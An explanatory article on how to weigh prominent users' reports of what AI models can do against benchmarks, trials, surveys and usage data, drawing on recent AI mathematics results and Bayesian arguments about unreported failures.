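# Testimony from prominent users as evidence about what AI systems can do

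## What counts as testimony about an AI system, and what it is weighed against

Testimony about an AI system is a person's public report of what the system did, or could not do, when they used it. Well-known mathematicians, programmers and scientists have published many such reports about large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Researchers, journalists and officials draw on these reports when they judge how capable AI has become. The usual alternative is systematic evaluation, in which a test's designers fix the tasks, the attempts and the scoring in advance and count failures as well as successes. How much weight a report deserves alongside such tests depends on what it is meant to show.

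In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, the Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) described giving OpenAI's model some open questions about sumsets from a paper by Mel Nathanson. If A is a set of k whole numbers, its sumset A + A contains every sum of two members of A, and the size of the sumset depends on which numbers are in A. Nathanson had proved that numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1 are enough to produce every achievable size, and asked whether a smaller range would do. After 17 minutes the model returned a construction whose range grows only like k², and Gowers checked that proof himself. For k = 20, 2ᵏ − 1 is over a million and k² is 400.

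He then asked about sums of h members instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had an exponential bound for this case, and over several prompts the model improved it to a polynomial one. Rajagopal had built his sets partly from powers of a fixed number m, which grow very fast. The model's construction instead uses a list of much smaller numbers u, each with its multiple mu, and keeps the additive coincidences that the proof needs. Rajagopal judged the argument almost certainly correct and wrote that he would have been proud to find the idea after a week or two. The model ran for just under two hours on the general case, including the write-ups.

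A model produced a new theorem that was correct as far as the best-placed reader could tell, and Gowers put it at the level of a reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD. The post doesn't establish how often the model does this, whether mathematicians achieve more with it than without it, or what it still can't do.

### Four kinds of claim

An existence claim is that a system has done a certain thing at least once. One good case is enough, and the witness's reputation matters less once others can check the output. How the output was produced is harder to check. The headline of The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* ends with "zero human help", but Gowers claimed only that he himself had made no serious mathematical contribution. In a section he wrote for Gowers's post, Rajagopal recalls asking the model, through Gowers, whether small sets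 with the right properties exist. So a specialist whose paper already contained most of the techniques helped pose the question, and judging how much that mattered would require the complete record of prompts.

A rate claim concerns how often a system succeeds on a stated class of tasks. Gowers could not have supported one from this episode, because he took all his questions from a single paper. He chose that kind of paper because its author would probably not have had a week or two for each question, so some were likely to be fairly easy. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and three other systems on ten research problems with unpublished solutions. It allowed one attempt within 24 hours, and about 30 expert referees graded the anonymised answers. Of the model's answers to the first six problems, the referees passed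 three and rejected three. One of the rejected answers relied on a theorem that the model attributed to an earlier paper, which does not contain it.

Counted results also need careful reading. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this total combines four systems and is not the success rate of any one of them. For the third batch, from October 2026, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists each system's score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten correctly, a system called ProofCouncil answered nine, and the other three answered four, three and none. Ten problems is a small sample, and even if they were drawn at random, seven successes would fit an underlying success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

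*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 200 conjectures sampled at random from recent mathematics papers. The models produced candidate proofs or counterexamples for 125 of them, at a median cost of between 40 cents and two dollars a pass. Covering so many conjectures meant giving up expert review, and another run of the same model checked each answer instead. Some of the "counterexamples" only exploited loose wording in the conjecture. Announcements of selected successes, by contrast, omit the number of problems attempted. When OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in the summer of 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that there was no information on how many other problems the same amount had been spent on without a solution.

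An effect claim is about uplift, which is how much better or faster people do with an AI system than without it. Uplift is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is what a person achieves with access to the system and Y₀ is what the same person would have achieved without it. Nobody observes both for the same person on the same task, and Rajagopal's "week or two" is an expert's guess at Y₀. A randomized trial deals with this problem by randomly assigning people or tasks to work with or without AI and comparing the averages. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates such trials from tests of capability because they treat the AI's help as an intervention on human subjects.

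Users' estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable even when sincere. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for a dataset, which would have taken many hours by hand but matters little to the project. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

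A limit claim is a claim that a system cannot do something. It is the hardest of the four to support from experience, because a failure may be due to the particular attempt rather than the system. In late April 2026, the contributors to First Proof tried their ten problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none. The formal test about five weeks later, with longer runs and different systems, produced the seven passes. Anyone who had published the April result as a limit of current AI would have had to withdraw the claim in June. Gowers (2026) is more guarded in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* He reports that the later GPT-5.6 Pro often reduces an open problem to a narrower question, which sounds promising at first, but that this can happen five times without progress. He suspects that the model lacks a sense of which directions are fruitful, but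 declines to say that LLMs will never acquire one.

The work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated tries and checking, goes by the name of elicitation. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, give a compact way to see why it matters. They model the observed score on a test item as

φ = θ + s + r + g + ε

where θ is the underlying capability on that item, s the shift due to phrasing, r the shift due to settings, g the shift due to context, and ε random noise. Repetition averages out ε. It leaves the other shifts in place, so a user who tries the same prompt ten times may get the same misleading answer ten times. First Proof offers a striking case. An earlier version of ProofCouncil consisted largely of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro inside a scaffold, meaning software that gives a model tools and runs it through repeated steps of work and checking. On a problem about stochastic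 differential equations the referees rated ProofCouncil's answer essentially flawless and rejected the plain model's. The first cost $313 to produce and the second $11. In the random sample of Jenne and colleagues, the count of candidate solutions stood at 82 after one pass, 108 after two and 125 after three, as stronger models took over the unsolved conjectures together with the earlier attempts.

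### The rival sources of evidence

Several other kinds of evidence bear on the same claims, and they differ considerably in cost and in how soon they are available. METR compares benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), randomized trials, data from wide deployment and surveys. Individual reports belong in that comparison too.

| Source | What it measures | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Success rate on a fixed set of tasks | High to build, fairly low to rerun | Months to build (First Proof's second batch took about three), hours or days to rerun |
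| Randomized trial | Uplift for the people and tasks in the trial | Very high | Slow, since people must do the work both with and without AI |
| Usage data | What large numbers of people do with a system | Relatively low | Continuous, once many people use the system |
| Survey | What users believe about their own gains | Low | Weeks to months (METR's ran from February to April 2026) |
| Individual report | What happened in one person's use | Very low | Days (Gowers published a little over a week after his trial) |

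No row is best on every count. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but METR notes the common worry about their external validity, meaning how far test results hold in real use. Usage data cover an enormous range of tasks but suffer from selection bias, because people choose which tasks to bring to a system. Trials give the cleanest comparison, but METR expects them to become more expensive as work without AI takes relatively longer. Speed matters more here than in most fields. By the October round of First Proof, which tested GPT-6 Astra, a careful study of the model Gowers used in May would have described a superseded product. An individual report is often the only evidence available in the week when people first want to know what a system can do.

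### Expertise in a field and expertise about AI

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman defines an expert as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply it to new questions there. Reports about AI usually involve two domains. Judging whether a proof is correct takes knowledge of mathematics, while predicting how often a model will produce a correct proof, for a given type of problem and amount of prompting, takes knowledge of how the software behaves. A superb mathematician may have little basis for that prediction beyond a few memorable sessions.

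Domain expertise is narrower than a famous name suggests. Gowers could vouch for the result on sums of two members, but he relied on Rajagopal for the general case, because vouching for it himself would have meant reading Rajagopal's paper closely. First Proof recruited three referees for every problem. Its editors observed that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error in the plain model's failed answer about stochastic equations.

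Expertise about AI systems differs from expertise in mathematics. Carro and colleagues say an evaluator should specify the exact version of the system, the means of access, the settings, the tools, the amount of computation allowed and the prompting technique. People who run evaluations know how these factors affect results from long records that include failures, but many of them could not follow a proof about sumsets. Mathematicians who write about their own use of AI often concede this gap in their knowledge. Gowers says he does not know how much of his experience applies to areas less centred on problems than combinatorics. Aaron Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, expects the usefulness of models to be "highly idiosyncratic", since people work in different ways on different kinds of problem.

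### Choosing whom to believe

A reader with neither kind of expertise still has to judge conflicting reports. Goldman gives five signs a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence, their interests, and their track records.

Arguments are of limited help to laypeople, who usually cannot judge the premises. Goldman suggests judging arguments indirectly, by which side has answers to the other's objections. For a report about AI, the equivalent test is whether the witness publishes the output, shows how the exchange went, and addresses the obvious doubts. Gowers links to the model's write-ups, gives timings to the second, and raises the objection that arguments which look clever often turn out to have precedents. This is good support for his claim that the model succeeded at least once, but it doesn't help a reader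 estimate how often it succeeds.

On agreement, Goldman has a small piece of probability theory that applies almost unchanged to social media. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two people who believe it. On learning that X believes H, a reader should multiply the odds on H by

P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H).

Y's agreement then contributes a further factor,

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H).

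If Y is equally likely to follow X whether H is true or false, that factor is 1 and Y adds no evidence, however reliable X is. A thousand people who repeat Gowers's story on his authority therefore add nothing to his own testimony. Rajagopal's agreement on the proof does add evidence, because he knew the underlying argument better than anyone and could have caught a mistake. Retelling can also change the claim. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes how The Decoder presented Gowers's August post as a verdict that LLMs are poor creative thinkers, although he had called OpenAI's latest results extraordinarily impressive.

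Appraisal by others covers degrees, prizes and professional standing. Goldman treats these as a form of agreement in which other experts vouch that a person has mastered the methods of their field. Mathematicians award the Fields Medal for someone's mathematics, so it is strong evidence that the winner can recognise a good idea in combinatorics. They don't judge how well the winner can estimate how often a model will produce such an idea.

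A source's interests are often the easiest sign of reliability for an outsider to judge. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying. For a report about AI, the relevant facts include employment, investments and privileged access to models. Gowers, for example, discloses a mild tie when he mentions that he was "fortunate to have been given access" to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

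Goldman thinks track record may be the best sign of all. Laypeople can use it, he argues, because some questions that only experts can answer now will be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Predictions about AI can be checked much sooner. In August 2026, after OpenAI's model had solved ten problems, Gowers volunteered that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them, a problem in Ramsey theory, solved in his lifetime. Readers can keep track of such remarks and note the direction in which a witness tends to err. But an accurate description of one model is evidence of the witness's judgement, and much weaker evidence about the model that replaces it a few months later.

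## Four views on how much weight testimony deserves

People who follow AI closely disagree about how much a report like Gowers's should change anyone's mind. Some want a count of every attempt before they conclude anything about ability. Others think what a skilled user gets from a model is more informative than an average over ordinary attempts. A third group looks first at what a witness stands to gain, and a fourth would rather combine several imperfect sources than rely on one. Few of them hold the same position for every kind of claim. For example, Terence Tao, the most prominent advocate of counting, has also accepted single AI proofs as real advances.

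### Count the attempts first

Tao (2026), a Fields medallist who uses AI in preparing his own papers, described a "strong reporting bias against disclosing negative results" in a post of 17 January. Someone who tries a model on an open problem and fails has little reason to say so, and a post about the failure is unlikely to spread. So the successes that become public are a skewed sample, even if they are all real. Tao was writing about the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, more than 600 of which were still open. He recommended a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records both failures and successes on these problems, and that put the success rate at only one or two per cent.

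In Patel's March interview *Terence Tao*, Tao explained how a low success rate can produce impressive headlines. AI tools "can buy scale, and you just pick the winners". A system that solves half of 20 problems and one that solves 1% of 1,000 would both be expected to produce ten solutions, and a reader who sees only those ten can't tell which system produced them. Tao also wanted a standard set of challenge problems, so that the public would not depend on companies that publish their successes and leave out the rest.

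Earlier in the same conversation, Tao told a story about small samples in astronomy. Johann Bode noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun roughly followed a geometric pattern, with one planet missing between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers then found Uranus where the pattern predicted, and later Ceres in the gap. But Neptune was far from its predicted place, and Tao calls the pattern a numerical fluke. He was not talking about AI at that point, but there too, a few striking successes can make a general rule look much better supported than it is.

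Tao (2026) returned to the problem in August, in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. He wrote the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template in which the word "some" stands in for each unspecified detail, such as the tools, the expense, the amount of human supervision and the success rate. Each way of filling in the blanks gives a different conjecture, so two people who argue over whether "AI can do mathematics" may have different conjectures in mind. Announcements usually name the tool and the problem, but they often omit the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing cost and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

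Counting outcomes is practical, and Tao has done it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports his and his colleagues' results with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Because the report includes the misses, readers can calculate a success rate for that list. In the same article, Tao describes the wider record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported" failures.

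*FrontierMath Erdős* turned his complaint into a test. Tom Adamczewski, who works at the research group Epoch AI, wrote it with Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs the main website of Erdős problems. They call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". To supply the denominator, Bloom drew up a fixed list of 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures still open on his site, and the paper reports every system's result on the whole list. Each system had one attempt at each conjecture, with no human guidance, no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

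A count's value as evidence depends on which problems are listed, though. Bloom describes his selection as "very personal and subjective", and he chose problems for their difficulty, so 3% is a poor guide to how the model would do on an ordinary research question. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), and one new idea might conceivably settle all seven. Counts also go out of date. In January Tao saw no sign that the median Erdős problem was within reach, but in May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of the most famous problems on Bloom's site.

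### Judge by skilled use

The opposing view emerged with GPT-3, the text model that OpenAI released in 2020. Early users found that small changes in wording could turn nonsense into a good answer. On 17 July, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling a model means having it generate an answer. Gwern added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, a different prompt and different settings eventually worked, so "the failure was mine".

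On a hard task, one success can be much stronger evidence about a model's ability than one failure. Suppose that a model with the ability answers a given prompt correctly with probability p, and that a model without it does so by luck with probability q. A success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by p/q, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q). For a difficult proof, q is tiny. If p = 0.1 and q = 0.0001, one success multiplies the odds by 1,000, while one failure multiplies them by about 0.9. Even 20 independent failures would only cut the odds to about an eighth of their starting value. Twenty runs of the same bad prompt would cut them by much less, because those failures share a cause.

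The same arithmetic shows where Gwern's principle stops working. On a yes-or-no question, q is a half, so if a model that knows the answer replies correctly 90% of the time, a correct reply raises the odds that it knows the answer by a factor of only 1.8. Hidden attempts also weaken the inference from a success to an ability, because someone who can try a thousand times and publish the best result has a much better chance of getting lucky than q suggests. Hidden attempts don't affect the existence claim, because a model that found a proof by luck still found it.

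Those who hold this view think selection distorts the evidence of failures as badly as the evidence of successes. In the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, one commenter complained that GPT-3's critics shared its bad answers even more eagerly than its admirers shared its good ones. The commenter cited a widely linked post by Kevin Lacker, which journalists and bloggers used as proof of GPT-3's stupidity. The commenter also described how a setting can cause a failure. A model's "temperature" controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. At zero, the model gives the same answer every time, so it can be wrong on every repetition even when drawing several varied answers and ranking them would almost always produce the right one.

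Differences in access still cause misunderstandings. In April 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than OpenAI's best. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it answered April 2024. He was responding to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had written that the free voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's top paid coding model did far more impressive work. Someone who tries the voice mode and reports that AI can't answer simple questions is accurately describing that product, but not what the best AI systems can do.

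There is some systematic evidence that users' skill affects what they see AI systems do. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 27,000 real conversations with chatbots. Fluent users took on more complex tasks, refined their goals as they went and examined the answers critically, while novices tended to be passive. The fluent users also ran into more failures. Anyone who judged a chatbot by failures per conversation would therefore rate it lower when fluent users were using it, even though they gave it more complex tasks.

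Even Adamczewski and Bloom, who built a counted test, concede part of this, warning that their scores may "substantially underestimate mathematical ability". A model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean because Lean's library lacks a standard theorem, which the model would have to prove there first. They also chose a $300 limit, and a higher one might have produced more solutions.

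The danger on this side is that if every bad result is blamed on the prompt, no failure can refute a claim that a model can do something. Gwern's wording is more careful, because it rules out only proof that an ability is absent and leaves room for evidence that it is. A claim that a model can't do something gains real support when many capable people with good tools and strong motives have tried different approaches and failed. It would gain more if they published what they tried.

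### Discount reports from interested parties

*Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on the online forum of the effective altruism movement, argues for considering AI companies' financial interests when judging their claims. Every new model costs billions of dollars to develop and may attract billions more in investment. The essay concludes that readers should treat model releases and the documents that come with them as "advertising designed primarily to attract customers and investors". The author objects to commentators repeating the claims without looking at how the company got its results, but doesn't think that everything in the documents is false.

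The main example is Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced but at first withheld from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. The podcaster Rob Wiblin told his audience that Anthropic's previous model could turn a bug in the Firefox browser into a working attack 1% of the time, and that Mythos could do it 72% of the time. The test used a mock-up of Firefox that lacked some critical defences, and Mythos nearly always relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. The 72% was accurate for Anthropic's test, but a listener would have taken it as the success rate for attacks on browsers in general.

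The essay's author is also suspicious of benchmark scores, which some people hope will replace testimony. Few benchmarks come with research showing that they measure the ability they are named for, and test answers leak into training data. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, had already argued that fast-rising scores do not establish an equally fast rise in general cognitive ability. A company can also choose which tests to run and which scores to put first, so a score that looks neutral may have been selected in the same way as a customer's endorsement.

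The essay criticizes companies and the commentators who repeat their claims. Its argument extends naturally enough to partners and favoured early users, since a company chooses whom to invite and those people may want another invitation. One software engineer who replied to the essay extended it to chief executives. The engineer recalled OpenAI's Sam Altman saying that if he had any free time, he would spend it reading reports written by his company's research tool. The engineer found this so obviously insincere that it cast doubt on everything else Altman had said.

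Other replies were critical. One reader complained that the essay applied "more rigour to the bullish case than the bearish one". The essay had cited an "independent" analysis in which much smaller models found many of the same flaws as Mythos. That analysis came from AISLE, which sells AI bug-finding and benefits commercially if the software around a model matters more than the model. AISLE's researchers had also given the models preselected pieces of code, which makes the search far easier, and had not reported a false-alarm rate. The same reader doubted that companies normally advertise by warning customers about the dangers of their own products or publishing long accounts of their own mistakes.

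The later discussion was better than most online arguments because participants cited specific cases. One was curl, a widely used program for moving data across networks, which both systems had scanned. AISLE's system found five officially catalogued vulnerabilities and Mythos found one, but Mythos went second, after developers knew about AISLE's finds, so the comparison favours AISLE. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development and had earlier changed his mind in favour of AI bug-finding, wrote that Mythos might be a little better than previous tools but not enough to make "a significant dent in code analyzing". The internet company Cloudflare, which had early access to Mythos, reported that other models found a fair number of the same bugs, but thought Mythos stood out in combining minor bugs into one serious attack. AISLE's founder eventually joined the discussion, disclosed his position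 and argued that his system had found flaws Mythos missed.

Everyone in that exchange had interests or opinions, so a reader who rejected every interested report would have had very little left. People changed their views when they were given details they could check. One participant who at first thought AISLE had more or less cheated was partly persuaded by a list of flaws it had found in another well-tested program. A person's stake in a result is a good reason to ask about the set-up and the failures, but a weaker reason to reject the result once those are public.

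### Pool sources with different blind spots

METR is more accommodating. In its May 2026 report, it calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement to other forms of evidence". METR's earlier study found that people tend to overrate their own gains from AI. But surveys can reach staff inside AI companies and cover matters that no benchmark or trial addresses, such as which abilities have impressed people most or where they have stopped using AI. The same defence applies to individual reports, which are often more detailed.

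METR's case relies on the alternatives also having serious faults. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, which may be a narrow slice of real work. Randomized trials are well controlled, but it is hard to infer a whole laboratory's progress from a developer's speed on assigned tasks. Usage data has selection bias. If each source misses something different, a person who consults all of them is less likely to miss something important.

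Sources can be pooled without being averaged, and averaging has a weakness. Averaging many sources reduces random error, but it removes their typical biases only if some sources err upwards and others downwards. METR notes concerns that benchmarks overstate what models do in real use, and that surveys have generally reported larger productivity gains than field experiments. If both biases run upwards, the average of a benchmark and a survey will also be too high. The size of the survey bias is uncertain, because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were better.

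A better way to pool sources is to use one to check another. METR did a little of this when it looked closely at the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. Public work was available for two of them, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR also asked everyone the main question in several ways, but it acknowledges that consistent answers would not have shown that the estimates were accurate, since someone who overrates the help they get can do so under any wording.

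Pooling is weak because it assigns no weights to the evidence. Someone who already believes that AI is transforming science can rely on the testimony, while someone who doesn't can rely on the slowest trial, and both can say they considered everything. METR's advice for surveys includes asking managers or productivity researchers and defining the quantity carefully. It is still a matter of judgement how far one spectacular report should shift a view based on several mediocre measurements, and the answer surely depends on the type of claim.

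### What a checkable result settles

Under all four views, a result anyone can check establishes an existence claim, whoever reports it. Tao writes that the correctness of a formally verified proof "no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author". In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said he had discovered it with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that a map built from polynomials can be undone by another polynomial map if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. A reader can test a proposed counterexample by computing the determinant and looking for two points that the map sends to the same place, and the result doesn't depend on Alpöge's standing or Anthropic's commercial hopes.

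Adamczewski and Bloom designed their test so that they don't need to trust the system. Their checking program compiles the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly the statement they set, rejects any extra assumptions and reruns every step through Lean's core. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, so Bloom reviewed the machine-written statements himself. Proofs in ordinary prose rely more on expert judgement. Tao says that the Erdős site has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, but that no expert has vouched for a substantial number of them. Several of the people who submitted these proofs said they weren't qualified to vouch for them.

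Advocates of counting have accepted individual cases when they were well checked. In January 2026, after an AI system solved Erdős problem 728 more or less on its own, Tao called it a demonstration of a "genuine increase in capability". Later that month, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, he described another AI proof as "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of its kind, while repeating his warning about unreported failures. Bloom had criticised using his website to measure AI progress because many of the problems AI solved there were obscure, but he now regards the solutions to three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, as a watershed.

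By autumn, little disagreement remained on this point. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems on 6 October, and says the release shocked even the firmest sceptics. A colleague who had always answered the author's enthusiasm for AI with calm counterexamples said over lunch, "I think I have chosen a good time to retire." The author expects mathematicians to trust Lean more and referees less. However, calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems attempted.

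### Where the views part

The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts, and several of them are open to measurement.

- How much do reported successes overstate the usual success rate? The way to find out is to fix a list of problems in advance, record every attempt and compare the result with what announcements had led people to expect.
- Do people with a stake in a system report better results than people without one? Reports from early users can be compared with what ordinary users of the same model find later.
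- Can users tell how much AI helps them? Tao told Patel that the papers he now writes would take five times as long without AI, but that without it he would write plainer papers, on which it saves him little time. A trial can set estimates like these against measured performance. In biology, trials can do the same for experts' warnings about what AI would enable a novice to do.
- How much of an expert's success belongs to the expert? Potts and Sudhof's conversations can't settle this, because the users chose their own tasks. A cleaner test would give specialists and novices the same model and the same problems.
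- What do standard tests miss, and do they err high or low? METR worries that benchmarks flatter models in real use, while Adamczewski and Bloom think their own test may do the reverse.
- Which kinds of testimony have held up in the past? A critic of *Against Credulous AI Hype* observed that confident claims about the fundamental limits of language models have a poor record. Another participant thought the same of an old claim from the other side, that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was too dangerous to release.
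- How reliable are staff reports when outsiders can't test the system at all? Later measurements by independent evaluators would give some idea, provided that the company records what its staff said at the time.

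## How unreported failures distort what the public hears

People who announce that an AI system has solved a problem seldom mention the failed attempts. Simple probability shows how much these unreported failures change what a reader can infer about the system.

### What one reported success is worth

Suppose a system solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. It fails N times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is

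1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a system has a 1% chance of solving each problem, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one problem, about 10% for ten and about 63% for 100. An owner who tries the system on 100 problems will therefore probably have a success to announce, even though it fails 99% of the time on average.

Now take a reader who thinks that a new model is either strong, in which case it solves 30% of problems of some kind, or weak, in which case it solves 1%. The reader starts with a 20% chance that it is strong, and then hears of one success. If the model had a single try, Bayes' rule gives

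P(strong | success) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.88.

If the owner tried 100 problems and announced only the best result, a strong model would almost certainly have produced a success to announce, and a weak model would have had a 63% chance of producing one. The same calculation then puts the probability that the model is strong at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.63), or about 28%.

| Tries behind the announcement | Chance that a strong model supplies a success | Chance that a weak model does | Reader's new probability of "strong" |
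|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 88% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% | 72% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 28% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the announcement doesn't help the reader tell which kind of model was used, because either kind would have led to it. A full record would have been far more informative. A strong model should solve about 30 problems out of 100, so a reader who learned that exactly one try in 100 had succeeded could almost rule one out.

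A single failure is much weaker evidence. A strong model fails 70% of the time, so one failure in one try lowers the probability that the model is strong only from 20% to about 15%. Someone who runs a model 100 times and posts the silliest answer provides practically no evidence about whether it is strong, since both strong and weak models will almost certainly fail at least once.

Readers rarely know N. If they think one try and 100 tries are equally likely, the answer is about 34%, much closer to the 28% for 100 tries than to the 88% for one. Long runs produce announcements much more often than single tries do, so an announcement is evidence of a long run.

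Unreported failures can distort what the public hears even if nobody conceals anything. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Thomas Bloom was surprised that, before May 2026, most new AI results on his website of Erdős problems had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. If 1,000 such people each make one attempt with a 1% chance of success, about ten will have a solution to post, and all ten can truthfully say that it worked the first time. The relevant number of attempts is the total made by everyone whose success the reader would have heard about.

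When all n independent tries fail, success rates up to about 3/n are still compatible with the record at the usual 95% level. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate, and this falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. In the test by Adamczewski and Bloom, four of the five models solved none of the 68 conjectures, so each could still have a success rate of up to about 4% on problems like these. GPT-6 Astra's 3% falls inside that range, so the scores alone are weak evidence that it is better than the other four.

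### Why silence is hard to read

A reader might try to correct for hidden attempts by treating silence about failures as an admission of them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out a well-known economic argument for doing so in separate papers in 1981. In the argument, sellers know the quality of their products and can prove it at no cost, but can't fake the proof. If buyers assume that a silent seller's goods are average, every seller with better than average goods gains by proving it. Once they do, the average among the silent sellers is lower, so the best of those remaining gain by disclosing too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain. Buyers who understand this will take silence to mean the worst possible quality, and almost everyone will disclose.

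Buyers have reason to assume the worst about information a seller withholds only if they know the seller has it. Listeners who hear about a proof don't know whether there were three tries or 3,000, or whether anyone kept count, so they can't assume that a company has a very low success rate just because it announces a solved problem without giving one.

Suppose companies' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and half of the companies have never measured theirs. Those companies have nothing to disclose, and the best guess for each one's rate is 50%. Readers can't distinguish them from companies that are withholding a low rate. Following the same steps as before, companies that know their rates publish them only if they are above √2 − 1, or about 41%. Readers therefore estimate every silent company's rate at about 41%, even if its true rate is 2%.

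In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, sellers can also prove what they disclose. A company can publish a solution to prove that it solved a problem, but a published list of 50 attempts doesn't show that there weren't 500 others. Setting the list of problems before anyone runs the system avoids this difficulty, particularly when an outsider chooses the list and runs the system.

Some announcements indicate that the reported results come from a larger set but don't give its size. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* called the company's August 2026 results "a selection" and mentioned that OpenAI tests its models on open research problems during development. This description was fair and alerted readers to the existence of other attempts.

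### The Erdős problems, with the failures included

The Erdős problems are the best place to compare announcements with counts because Bloom's website lists them publicly. In Quanta Magazine's last tally, the site had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

In his January post, Tao described two filters, one on which results users report and one on which reports then spread. Together they can severely distort what the public hears, even if every post is true. If a tool succeeds 1.5% of the time, and users post every success but only one failure in 100, about 60% of the posts will be about successes. If each success also reaches ten times as many people as each failure, about 94% of what people see will be successes.

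The 1.5% in that example is the middle of the range shown at the time in the record kept by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven. It is now a historical figure, for models of the GPT-5.2 generation. The Decoder noted that the successes clustered among the easier problems. Tao didn't see the low rate as a reason to dismiss the tools. With more than 600 problems open, one or two per cent is still six to a dozen solutions, and he called the resulting set of contributions impressively large.

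A team led by Google DeepMind gave a more detailed count in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026). The team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model, on all 700 problems that the site listed as open in early December 2025. Aletheia checks its own answers in ordinary language, and this check passed 212 of them as possibly correct. Human mathematicians judged 137 of those fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, and couldn't give a clear verdict on the other 12.

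| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia's own check passed the answer | 212 | 30% |
| Human graders found it technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| It answered the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| It also appeared to be new | 4 | 0.6% |

An announcement could have quoted the figure in any of these rows. The largest drop among the answers that people had confirmed, from 63 to 13, came from excluding those that solved the problem as written but missed its point. Often Aletheia had interpreted a technical term in a valid sense that differed from the site's convention. In one case Erdős had misstated the problem in a paper, and Aletheia correctly solved the misstated version.

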